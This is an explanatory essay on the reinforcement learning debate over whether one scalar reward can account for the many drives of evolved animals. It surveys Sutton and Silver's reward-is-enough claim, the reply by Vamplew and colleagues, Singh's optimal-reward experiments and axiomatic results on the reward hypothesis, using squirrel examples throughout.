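# Can a Single Reward Signal Capture the Many Drives of Evolved Animals?

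## What is the disagreement about?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program tries things, receives a reward signal that tells it how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to get more of that signal. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, came to it from the psychology of animal learning. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he called it obvious that animals learn by reward and penalty, and amazing that AI once left this out.

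In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed that maximising reward, which they took to be a single number, is enough to account for all intelligence, natural and artificial. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that an animal has many drives and one number cannot represent them all. A drive, such as hunger, thirst or the avoidance of pain, is an internal motive that belongs to one need or class of outcomes. Defenders of the single number answer that an animal that trades its drives off against each other has, in effect, already put them on one scale.

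### A squirrel that needs food and water

Suppose a squirrel lives on a hillside with nut trees at the top and a stream at the bottom. In reinforcement learning, the squirrel is called an *agent*. At each step it is in some *state*, which is the information that its reward and next situation depend on. The state includes the squirrel's position on the hill and any hawk overhead. The modeler may also choose to include its hunger and thirst. The squirrel takes an *action* (climb, descend, eat, drink, freeze) and ends up in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state, for instance "when thirsty and no hawk is about, go downhill".

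*Reward* is the signal the squirrel receives at each step that says how well it is doing. Let a nut pay 5 and a drink pay 3. The squirrel's aim is to get a large *return*, the total of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, fixes how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

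G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the squirrel is at the stream, the nuts are four steps away, and it has time for only one of the two. The drink is worth 3. With γ = 0.9, the nuts are worth 5 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.3, so the squirrel climbs. With γ = 0.8, the nuts are worth only about 2, so it stays and drinks. Since hawks and empty trees make outcomes uncertain, the quantity to maximise is the *expected* return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

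Reward differs from the squirrel's sense of how things are going, which the field calls a *value function*, a learned prediction of future return. Sutton's example, in the same conversation with Hanson, is chess. Every reward is zero until the game ends, yet the player feels better or worse off with each move because the predicted result changes. A squirrel that finds the stream in dry weather is likewise better off before it drinks. An animal could therefore have many likes, fears and subgoals while pursuing a single reward, so a rich emotional life is not by itself evidence of several rewards.

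So far the reward has been one number, a *scalar*. A *vector* reward is a list of numbers, one per objective. With the entries in the order food, water, a nut now gives (5, 0) and a drink gives (0, 3). These vectors alone do not determine whether the squirrel should climb or descend. For that it needs a *utility function*, which gives each outcome one number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The simplest is a weighted sum of the entries. With weights of 1 and 1, the nut is worth 5 and the drink 3, as before, so the nut is better. With weights of 1 and 2, the drink is worth 6, so the drink is better. Turning several rewards into one number with such a function is *scalarisation*, and using a weighted sum with fixed weights is *linear* scalarisation. The squirrel's scalar reward therefore already depends on how much a drink is worth in nuts, which was settled before the signal arrived.

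Hunger and thirst fit this picture a little awkwardly. Hanson asked whether a furnace that keeps a house warm is a kind of reward maximiser. Sutton replied that homeostasis, which means holding some quantity at its proper level, resembles reward maximisation in one way and is its opposite in another. He said that a homeostatic device drives an error to zero and is told what to do, whereas a reward maximiser has to work out for itself what to do. A thirsty animal seems to do some of each.

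### The reward hypothesis and the reward-is-enough hypothesis

Two claims about reward have similar names and are easy to confuse. The older is the *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton stated in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines a version on which every goal or purpose amounts to getting the highest expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives.

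The reward hypothesis is a claim about which goals a reward can express. Suppose someone wants the squirrel to reach spring well fed without ever crossing open ground in daylight. If the hypothesis is right, there is a way to assign numbers to the squirrel's moments so that pursuing the highest expected total is equivalent to pursuing that goal. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, separates the question of what a task is from the question of which signal can express it. The slides offer three candidates for what a task might be: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are the particular histories an agent might live through. Under any of these definitions, the hypothesis becomes a mathematical claim that can be proved or refuted, that for any task and any environment there is a reward function that realises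 the task in that environment. Bowling and colleagues instead look for the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold for it, and expect neither a plain yes nor a plain no.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed the *reward-is-enough hypothesis* to explain abilities. They suggested that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be "understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they exist because they help an agent get reward. The reward is whatever signal the agent gets as it interacts with its environment. Their example of a natural agent is a squirrel, whose reward might be to survive as long as possible, to reproduce, or to suffer as little pain as possible. To survive a winter, a squirrel must tell sound nuts from rotten ones, remember where it buried its stores, keep other squirrels from digging them up, and notice hawks. On this account,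 nobody needs to posit separate goals for perception, memory and social behaviour, because a rich enough environment makes them all useful for survival. They hope to explain knowledge and learning, perception, imitation, social intelligence, language, generalisation, and general intelligence in this way.

A person can accept the reward hypothesis and reject the reward-is-enough hypothesis, or the reverse. A single scalar reward might be able to express every goal, but pursuing it might produce few abilities because the environment is too simple or the learner too weak. Or some goals might be impossible to express as a scalar reward, while the goals that can be are enough to produce perception, memory and speech. The theorems about the reward hypothesis therefore bear only indirectly on the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

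Sutton narrowed the newer claim in the conversation with Hanson, who had found little in the article about how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton answered that the article could not explain this because it is about the problem, and that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". In his view, an agent needs a model to get reward, and reward drives it to build one. He compared the distinction between problem and solution to the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation, which separate what a system computes, and why, from the procedures and the tissue that carry out the computation. Sutton placed reinforcement learning at the level of what and why.

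The sentence that states the reward-is-enough hypothesis does not specify what kind of reward it means, but Vamplew and colleagues found that the article defines reward as a "special scalar observation". They also found that Silver and colleagues had considered competing objectives, writing that a scalar signal can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. So nobody in this dispute denies that squirrels want both food and water. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent both wants, as the weighted sum above does.

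Sutton presents his defence of the single number as more of a working preference than a proof. He told Hanson that people feel they have several goals, such as money, a house, a car and personal relationships, but that these are parts of getting reward, and they conflict because no one can have everything. He said that apparent choices between goals are "really between strategies" for one ultimate goal. He granted that a good home life and a good working life may seem impossible to compare, but said that people make such choices all the time and are good at it. When Hanson pressed him on whether reward might have many dimensions, since curiosity seems to count for something apart from food and drink, Sutton said "Maybe, but maybe not". He would keep the single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

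In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Patel asked what the reward function of a general learner would be, and Sutton called it "arbitrary". He said that a chess player's reward is for winning, a squirrel's may have to do with getting nuts, and an animal's in general is for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He thought there should also be a component for a growing understanding of the environment. Pain, pleasure and understanding look like the first entries of a vector, but Sutton treats them as components of one reward without explaining how they add up. His critics ask how they are weighted against one another.

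### The reply by Vamplew and colleagues

The twelve authors keep the idea of reward maximisation but argue against limiting reward to a single number, or scalar. They posted their reply in 2021 and published a revised version in a journal in 2022.

They begin with theory, observing that an agent with a scalar reward must pursue either one of the objectives that Silver and colleagues list for the squirrel or some combination of them. A fixed weighted sum is a limited way to combine objectives. Some compromises are optimal, meaning that no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another, yet no set of fixed weights ranks them first. Some preferences cannot be represented by a single number at all. Their example is lexicographic ordering, in which one objective takes absolute priority. A squirrel with such preferences would accept no extra risk from hawks for any quantity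 of nuts, and would consider nuts only when choosing between equally safe options.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make an agent more flexible. A squirrel that has only ever received one total reward for nuts and water has learned only one trade-off between them. If the trade-off changes, it has to learn again, whereas an agent that tracked the two rewards separately could reweight them immediately. The strength of this argument depends on what the state includes. If the state includes thirst, a scalar reward can be higher for water when the squirrel is thirsty, and a drought makes the squirrel thirstier without changing how reward depends on thirst. The argument still holds when preferences change in a way the state doesn't record. Vamplew and colleagues also contend that vector rewards are the general case, since a scalar is a vector with a single entry.

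Next they go through the list of abilities, and here they concede a good deal. Knowledge, learning and imitation need nothing beyond a scalar reward, they agree, and a scalar reward is enough for language to arise. Their objections concern the rest:

- Perception involves a trade-off between the cost of gathering information and the cost of a mistake, and the balance need not stay fixed over time.
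- Human language serves several purposes at once, as when a speaker tries to persuade someone without losing their trust.
- Generalisation to new situations is within reach of a scalar agent, but generalisation to a changed reward is a problem for it, because it has observed nothing else.
- Social life involves several parties with different needs, and the mathematics changes with the number of objectives. In a standard game with scalar payoffs there is always a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. With vector payoffs there may be none.

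These arguments vary in strength. The point about equilibria identifies a real mathematical difference, but it shows that games with several objectives are harder to solve, not that an agent with one objective cannot become socially intelligent. The claim about social intelligence in general is that it is "more naturally expressed" as a multi-objective problem, which Silver and colleagues could accept without giving up their position.

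The biological part of the reply is the most relevant to evolved animals. Vamplew and colleagues argue that natural selection may work on one criterion, reproductive success, but the animals it produces do not pursue that criterion as such. They pursue innately rewarding things such as food, drink and sex, which psychologists call primary reinforcers, and each of these is itself a family of objectives. Even salt intake has several monitors: receptors on the tongue, internal signals of ingestion, and detectors of blood concentration. Because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single reward signal could combine the two.

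They then look for a single signal in the brain and find no good candidate. The obvious one is dopamine, a chemical messenger that neurons release when a reward arrives unexpectedly. But dopamine, they write, tracks the error in the animal's prediction of reward, not reward itself. Sutton agrees. He told Hanson that dopamine is not a reward, and identified it with the momentary change in the value function. Both sides can therefore accept the standard account of dopamine and still disagree about whether animals predict one quantity or many. Vamplew and colleagues even allow that a region at the front of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, may hold something like a *common currency*, a single internal scale for comparing different kinds of reward. They add that the relative values of these rewards change with context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. If someone did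 find a single global signal, they would regard it as "hard-coded" to achieve many objectives. This reply protects their position from much of the evidence that could count against it, and it suggests that part of the disagreement is over what to call a single objective.

A natural reply is that pursuing a single scalar reward could itself produce agents with several internal rewards, as evolution seems to have done. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen in computers too, and note that internal rewards can give immediate feedback about later benefits, as when a tongue detects a nutrient. But they argue that an artificial agent would have to alter its own structure to develop such rewards, and that building in several rewards from the start is more practical. This may be sound advice for engineers, but it does little to counter the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about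 what can arise from one reward and could be true even if other methods are quicker.

Vamplew and colleagues end their reply by arguing that a powerful artificial agent with a single scalar reward may behave unsafely or unethically, and that people could more easily inspect and correct an agent whose objectives stay separate. This argument does not depend on the one from biology, because they intend it to hold even if such a reward can produce intelligent behaviour.

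Other critics object to more than the use of a single scalar reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, language or social intelligence, so a longer list of rewards would presumably not satisfy him. He traces the idea to radical behaviourism and to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic theory. When Hanson had earlier raised the comparison with behaviourism, Sutton replied that reinforcement learning studies what goes on inside the mind, which the behaviourists refused to do. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the whole field. The other two are a focus on modelling environments more than agents, and the treatment of learning as the search for a solution rather than as adaptation.

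### Three questions

Much of the argument passes between three questions without marking the change:

1. *Description.* Can an observer describe the animal's behaviour as the maximisation of one number?
2. *Learning.* Does the animal's learning use one number?
3. *Design.* Should someone who builds an artificial agent give it one number?

Silver and colleagues mostly claim that behaviour can be described as maximising reward, as their phrase "understood as" suggests. Sutton's remark about the problem and the solution is also about description. Silver and colleagues also recommend reward maximisation as a path to general artificial intelligence, which is a claim about design. The biology in the reply by Vamplew and colleagues is mostly evidence about learning and the mechanisms behind it. To use this evidence against the descriptive claim, they must also assume that behaviour produced by several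 mechanisms cannot match the maximisation of any single number, which is open to doubt.

Whether an animal learns from a single reward is a separate question from whether its choices can be described as maximising one. A squirrel could have one learning system for food, another for water, and a fixed rule that hands control to whichever need is more pressing. It would have no single reward in its head, but if its choices were orderly enough, an observer might be able to write down one reward that it behaves as if it were maximising. Another squirrel could learn every habit from one chemical signal but learn badly, so that it prefers nuts to water, water to shade, and shade to nuts, all in the same state and with the same prospects. Its choices would not maximise any single reward, even though it learns from one signal.

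Neither squirrel example settles how to design artificial agents. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a program for a board game such as Go may have a single, clearly defined objective, and one reward would suit that program however squirrels work. Even if every animal turned out to be driven by a single reward, an engineer might still want a robot to score speed, cost and harm separately, so that after an accident someone could check which of them the robot had compromised.

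## If natural selection favours one thing, why do animals want many?

Both sides of this dispute accept that natural selection has a single criterion, *fitness*, which here means success in reproduction. They disagree about how a process with one criterion produces an animal that wants food, water, sex and company, and about whether those wants amount to one reward.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, describe evolution as maximising fitness through mutation and the mixing of genes across a population. In their framework, reproductive success is one possible reward signal, and it has driven the emergence of natural intelligence. In their account, selection may explain the brain a baby is born with, while trial-and-error learning may explain how that brain becomes an adult's. This learning uses an *intrinsic* reward, a signal that arises inside the animal and serves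 fitness but is distinct from it.

This account treats both the evolutionary process and the animal as maximisers, and it stretches the word "reward" to cover what each of them maximises. Silver and colleagues define reward as an observation that the agent receives at every time step, but a squirrel does not receive a running count of its descendants. If fitness is a reward at all, it is a reward for the evolutionary process, and the squirrel's brain receives something else.

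Vamplew and colleagues base their biological argument on this gap. They write that an animal need not store any representation of reproduction as a goal. They find several objectives at each of at least five levels of analysis. Besides bodily needs and brain signals, they cite people's moral concerns, such as equality, loyalty and the avoidance of harm, and a list of ten human values that includes security and benevolence.

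The lists of values matter little here, since Sutton already grants that people can name many things they want. The point about reproduction is harder to answer. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and a warbler that fails to spot the egg will feed the chick. This satisfies whatever drive leads birds to feed chicks, but the warbler gains no descendants. The example shows that the warbler's reward is not fitness, but not whether it has one reward or a dozen. To decide that, we have to ask what kind of inner reward a process with one criterion would build. Satinder Singh had worked on that question more than ten years before he and three others proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

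### The optimal reward problem

Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given and has nothing to say about its origin. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed to treat the reward itself as something to search for. In 2010 they extended the idea with Jonathan Sorg. The problem has four ingredients:

- a particular learner A, with its learning method, its memory and its lifespan;
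- a set R of reward functions that A could learn from, each of which returns one number;
- a collection of environments, with a probability P for each;
- a fitness function F, which gives a whole life history h a single score.

Pick a reward function r from R, draw an environment E, let the learner live out its life there while it learns from r, and score that life with F. Repeat this for many environments and average the scores. The *optimal reward* r* is the reward function with the highest average:

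r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E is drawn from P and h is the life that A leads in E when it learns from r

The learner never receives F. Evolution, or a designer, searches for a reward that works across many environments. Inside that search, the learner searches within one lifetime for behaviour that earns that reward in the environment it occupies.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward can never do worse than a reward that reports fitness, because the fitness-reporting reward is itself a member of R. They argue that some other reward does strictly better when the learner is limited. A learner could reach the fittest behaviour from a fitness signal alone if it had enough time in a stable environment and a learning method that was sure to find the best policy, but real learners die first or cannot observe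 everything they need to know. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom they quote, had reached a similar conclusion about human desires. An agent with a perfect grasp of cause and effect would do best to want only descendants, but an agent without it does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating and sex.

### An agent that is hungry and thirsty

In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal. Its world is a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms joined by gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. They chose the two corners at random for each environment and kept them fixed for the animal's life of 75,000 steps. The animal can move in four directions, though a move sometimes fails, and it can eat or drink.

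Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, but it then has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. It cannot eat while thirsty. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly and is useful only because it lets the agent eat.

The agent's state consisted of its position and whether it was hungry and thirsty, but the reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, which gives four possible conditions. Singh and colleagues assigned each condition a number between −1 and 1 and tried 3,240 such reward functions. For each one, they simulated lives in many sampled environments and averaged the fitness. They repeated this for a range of learning rates and amounts of random exploration, and kept the best average for each reward function. They used this exhaustive search in place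 of evolution, without simulating mutation or breeding.

Some of the 3,240 functions were *fitness-based*, which means that they gave one number for being fed and another for being hungry and ignored thirst. Many functions that took account of thirst beat the best of these throughout the agent's life. The best function of all gave the following rewards:

| Hungry? | Thirsty? | Fitness gained in the step | Best reward found |
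|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | −0.05 |
| yes | no | 0 | −0.01 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1.0 |
| no | no | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent spends nearly all its time in the two hungry conditions, so Singh and colleagues focus on the difference between the rewards for those conditions, −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04, which they call the thirst penalty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made being free of thirst so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough.

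A reward for drinking helps even though a drink has no fitness value of its own, probably because of how the agent learns. The agent estimates the future return from each action in each state. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. After the first meal, only the action that led straight to the food gains value. The action before that gains value the next time the agent passes through, and so on. If the agent learns from food alone, value has to spread back in this way along the whole path from food to water before drinking gains any. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately.

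The size of the small negative rewards matters too. The agent's value estimates start close to zero, so if hunger brings a small negative reward, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. The simplest fitness-based rewards, which are positive when the agent is fed and zero otherwise, lack this effect, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why even the best of them did very poorly.

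So a single criterion that ignores water produced an agent that goes back and forth between food and water and gets less reward when it is thirsty. The agent has two drives, but its reward is still a scalar. Hunger and thirst are part of the state that the reward depends on, as they would be for a squirrel whose reward for a drink rises as it gets thirstier. Anyone who argues that animals must have a vector reward just because they get hungry and thirsty has to explain why this agent is not a counterexample.

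The 2010 paper also describes a bird that searches for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Each time it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird cannot see it until it stands on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating averaged about 1 worm in its life, because it got stuck, while a bird that moved at random averaged about 61. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found brought in about 409. It was a weighted sum that gave 0.147 to having just eaten and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not done recently in that place. Selection for eating alone thus favoured a reward in which novelty had nearly seven times the weight of food. Searching for the reward that produces the most fitness is also one answer to the question of where the weights in such a sum come from.

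In these experiments, Singh and colleagues searched only among scalar rewards. The results therefore show that a single number can represent several wants, but not that evolution would favour this over a vector reward.

### Separate drives or one ranking

One reason to expect separate signals is that a genome could specify them with fewer settings. The table above has four entries because it covers two needs, each either present or absent. Ten such needs would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries, while ten separate signals, one per need, would require only ten settings. But if the animal then adds the ten signals together, the total is a scalar again. The important question is therefore how the animal combines its signals when they conflict, which philosophers who study the evolution of motivation have debated.

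Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), asked what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks instead of on the sensation of thirst. According to Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Sterelny's answer was that most animals would gain very little. An animal needs something like beliefs to cope with an outside world full of deception. But the parts of its body share the same interests and gain nothing by deceiving each other, so signals of thirst or hunger should be reliable. When two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can settle which one takes control, without the animal representing how much each outcome is worth.

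Sterelny uses "preference" in a demanding sense, to mean a representation of a goal in the outside world that the animal can use to reason about how to achieve it. He thinks that humans, their close relatives and perhaps a few other species have such preferences, and that even humans have them incompletely. In his view, their advantages include coping with new needs, handling a large repertoire of actions, and resolving conflicts without just letting the strongest drive win. Spurrett objects that Sterelny gives little reason to think that drives must settle conflicts by winner-take-all, or that an animal with preferences would need fewer motivational states.

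The draft *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) uses "preference" in a more modest sense, to mean an internal state that represents the value of an action in a given situation. Such a state need not be conscious or involve reasoning. Its function is to select actions efficiently. Actions differ in their benefits, in the energy, water and time they use, and in how much they expose the animal to predators. The animal's needs also keep changing, so doing the right thing at the right time involves trade-offs. An animal that attaches values to its options, and updates them as its needs change, can handle these trade-offs better than one that does not.

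He also doubts that a body's internal states are as easy to detect as Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so a body has to combine many uneven signals to detect whether it is too cold. Even within a body, interests are imperfectly shared, since an individual's genes can conflict and parasites have interests of their own.

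Spurrett accepts that some animals manage without comparing values. Sea slugs will eat almost anything, including eggs, but while they lay their own eggs they release a hormone that suppresses eating. This simple mechanism works without the slug having to represent its eggs as bad food. But a fixed ranking of drives wastes opportunities. If thirst always outranks hunger, a slightly thirsty squirrel will leave a tree full of nuts for a sip of water. Spurrett adds that animals still choose within a single drive, as herring gulls do when they favour some eggs over others for brooding, and that switching between drives has its own advantages and disadvantages.

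It is unclear how far the two philosophers disagree, as Spurrett himself says. If a drive represents how strong a need is, and the animal weighs that strength against other drives, then the drive functions as a preference in Spurrett's sense. Their real disagreement is over the fixed ranking. In the later *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett takes preferences as the starting point, arguing that states which represent the world don't benefit an animal enough to justify the resources they use unless something sets priorities among its possible activities.

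Spurrett's argument supports the idea that an animal compares its options on a single scale when it chooses. But the animal need not learn from a single reward, because separate learning systems could feed into one ranking. Vamplew and colleagues could accept that an animal works this way, and so could Silver and colleagues, who would use the ranking to describe its behaviour.

### Is fitness itself a sum?

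Singh and colleagues allow the fitness function to take any form, but in their experiments it is the number of fed steps. Reinforcement learning likewise maximises an expected sum. In a changing environment, however, natural selection does not always favour the type with the highest average number of offspring.

Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, and that a year is good or bad for every squirrel at once. Cautious squirrels stay near the nest, and their numbers grow by a factor of 1.1 in any year. Bold squirrels forage far away. Their numbers double in a good year and halve in a bad one. A third lineage produces both kinds, so that three in ten of its members are bold each year. Start each lineage with 100 squirrels and run it for twenty years, ten good and ten bad:

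| Lineage | Good year | Bad year | Average factor | Squirrels after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | about 673 |
| Bold | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Mixed | 1.37 | 0.92 | 1.145 | about 1,012 |

The bold lineage has the highest average yearly growth factor but doesn't grow in the long run, because a doubling followed by a halving leaves it where it started. Populations multiply from year to year, so their long-run growth depends on the average *logarithm* of the yearly factor. For the bold lineage this is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 0.5 = 0, and for the cautious one it is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. This result depends on the squirrels in a lineage having good and bad years together. If each bold squirrel had good and bad years independently of the others, a large bold lineage would grow by a factor of about 1.25 every year and would outgrow the other two.

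This partly supports scalar reward, because the logarithm of a lineage's size is a sum over the years, so long-run growth is still an expected sum of one number per year. But that number describes the lineage, and it does not translate neatly into a reward for each squirrel. If each squirrel's reward were the logarithm of the factor for its own way of life, it would be 0.095 a year for caution and 0 for boldness, so every squirrel would choose caution and the lineage would end up with 673 members instead of 1,012. The mixed lineage does best because some of its members do what looks worse for each of them alone. One scalar reward could still produce the mixture, for example if squirrels were born with different temperaments and the reward depended on temperament, but that reward would differ from the criterion that selected the mixture.

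Even the idea of a single criterion is a simplification. Spurrett notes that the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha denies that natural selection generally tends to maximise fitness, so whether it has done so for a given trait is an empirical question. Spurrett tries to make his own argument hold whether an organism's ultimate goal is reproduction, a mixture of survival and reproduction, or the net effect of what each of its genes would favour.

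### From one criterion to a number of rewards

A single selection criterion does not determine how many parts an animal has. Selection for reproduction gave mammals one heart, two kidneys and many digestive enzymes. Likewise, the fact that selection favours only fitness does not imply that animals have only one reward. Nor does wanting several things imply several rewards, since Singh and colleagues' agent shows that an animal that wants food and water need not have two.

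The inference from fitness to an animal's own scale of value is also weak. Some scholars have linked fitness closely to *utility*, the economist's measure of how well an agent's preferences are satisfied, because both seem to measure success in dealing with the environment. *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) distinguishes the two by comparing animals that change their environment to suit their needs with cases in which the preferences themselves adapt. A squirrel that came to like the sour nuts it can reach would satisfy more of its preferences without leaving more young as a result.

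Selection affects how drives combine, because animals that trade them off badly leave fewer descendants. Spurrett argues that if only efficiency mattered, organisms would represent the expected value of all their options completely and consistently, and he thinks none do. Such representations take resources to build and run, and selection can work only with the available designs. We should therefore expect roughly a mixture of shared scales, crude overrides and separate signals. Finding out how much of each a given animal has requires experiments on its choices and its brain.

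## Can several drives be folded into one reward?

An animal with separate signals for hunger, thirst and pain can still do only one thing at a time. If its choices among possible futures form a consistent ranking, we can turn that ranking into numbers using a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem works the same way for any number of drives, and the strongest case for a single reward starts from it.

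### Four axioms about preferences

The theorem is about preferences among gambles. A gamble for the squirrel might be a 70% chance of a day with four nuts and no water, and a 30% chance of a day with one nut and one drink. A day that is certain to happen is a gamble with a single outcome. Bowling and colleagues, whose analysis of the reward hypothesis builds on the theorem, take the outcomes to be *histories*, finite sequences of observations and actions. The preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

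- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the squirrel prefers one of them or is indifferent. A squirrel that likes two nuts exactly as much as one drink passes. A squirrel with no preference either way, not even indifference, fails, and some philosophers think certain pairs of goods are like that.
- *Transitivity.* If the squirrel likes two nuts at least as much as a drink, and a drink at least as much as an hour in the shade, it likes two nuts at least as much as the hour in the shade.
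- *Independence.* Suppose the squirrel prefers a nut to a drink. Now a coin decides whether it gets a berry or the thing it chose, nut or drink. It should still choose the nut, however the coin is weighted, because the berry is equally likely either way.
- *Continuity.* Suppose the squirrel likes a day with plenty of food and water best, a day with just a drink next, and a day with nothing least. Then for some probability p, it is indifferent between the certain drink and a gamble that gives the best day with probability p and the worst day otherwise.

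Continuity lets us assign utilities on a scale from 0 for the worst day to 1 for the best. If the squirrel's break-even probability for the drink is 0.6, the drink has a utility of 0.6. A drink with a hawk overhead might have a break-even probability of only 0.1. Hunger, thirst and fear can all affect these probabilities, which are the only information about the squirrel that the method uses.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms exactly when some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

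Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have shown that people depart from this model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone who pursues it, so a person may pursue a rational goal badly. This reply works well when an engineer can write the goal down, but it is weaker for a squirrel, whose goals we can infer only from its body and behaviour.

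### A reward for each step

The theorem gives a utility to a whole history, while a reinforcement learner needs a reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues bridge the gap with a simple construction. The reward for a step is the utility that the step adds to the history so far. If h is the history and t is the new step,

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Suppose the squirrel judges a day by whichever it had less of, nuts or drinks, so that the utility is the smaller of the two counts. Here is one day under that rule:

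| Step | Nuts so far | Drinks so far | Utility | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drink | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| drink | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| drink | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 2, the utility of the whole day. Their sum always equals the day's utility because each step starts from the utility where the previous step ended, so the values between the first and last cancel.

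No weighted sum of nuts and drinks could represent these preferences. The squirrel prefers a day with two of each to a day with four nuts and no water, and to a day with four drinks and no food. Under any fixed weights, the balanced day scores halfway between the other two, so it can never score higher than both. The scalar reward in the table does rank the balanced day above both. Silver and colleagues mention only weighted combinations, so they claim less than they could.

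The table also shows that the reward depends on the past as well as on the current step, since the third drink earns nothing although it is the same act as the first. This squirrel needs to remember only two counts, but in general the reward may depend on the complete history. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or an outside observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it. They grant that, under this construction, the reward hypothesis holds trivially for any preferences that satisfy the four axioms. They then ask the harder question of when a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, is enough.

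### The fifth axiom

Their answer is a single further axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be one step, say an uphill climb, and let A and B be two futures, say a day of nuts and a day of water. Write t·A for the climb followed by A. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same climb before both futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the climb. The climb can shrink or eliminate the squirrel's preference for nuts over water, but it cannot reverse that preference or shrink some preferences more than others.

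Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. If γ(t) is ½, the first gamble gives a two-thirds chance of the climb followed by nuts and a one-third chance of water with no climb. The second gives a two-thirds chance of the climb followed by water and a one-third chance of nuts with no climb. Under the axiom, the squirrel must be indifferent between them. If the nuts are worth 4, the water 1 and the climb −0.5, the climb followed by nuts is worth −0.5 + ½ × 4 = 1.5 and the climb followed by water is worth −0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0, so both gambles have an expected value of 4/3.

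The reward follows from the axiom in one line. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing has happened, and set its utility to 0. The axiom becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A)

where u(t) is the utility of a history that contains only the step t. Call that number r(t). The utility of any history is now the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, which is the usual formula for a return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

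Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences over gambles on histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward, together with a discount that depends on the step, whose expected return ranks the gambles in the same order. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor, and they give an efficient algorithm that builds it from the preferences. The discount also depends on the preferences. A factor of 1 at every step gives the plain sum of rewards, and a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting. A factor of 0 excludes all later rewards, as when a hawk catches the animal.

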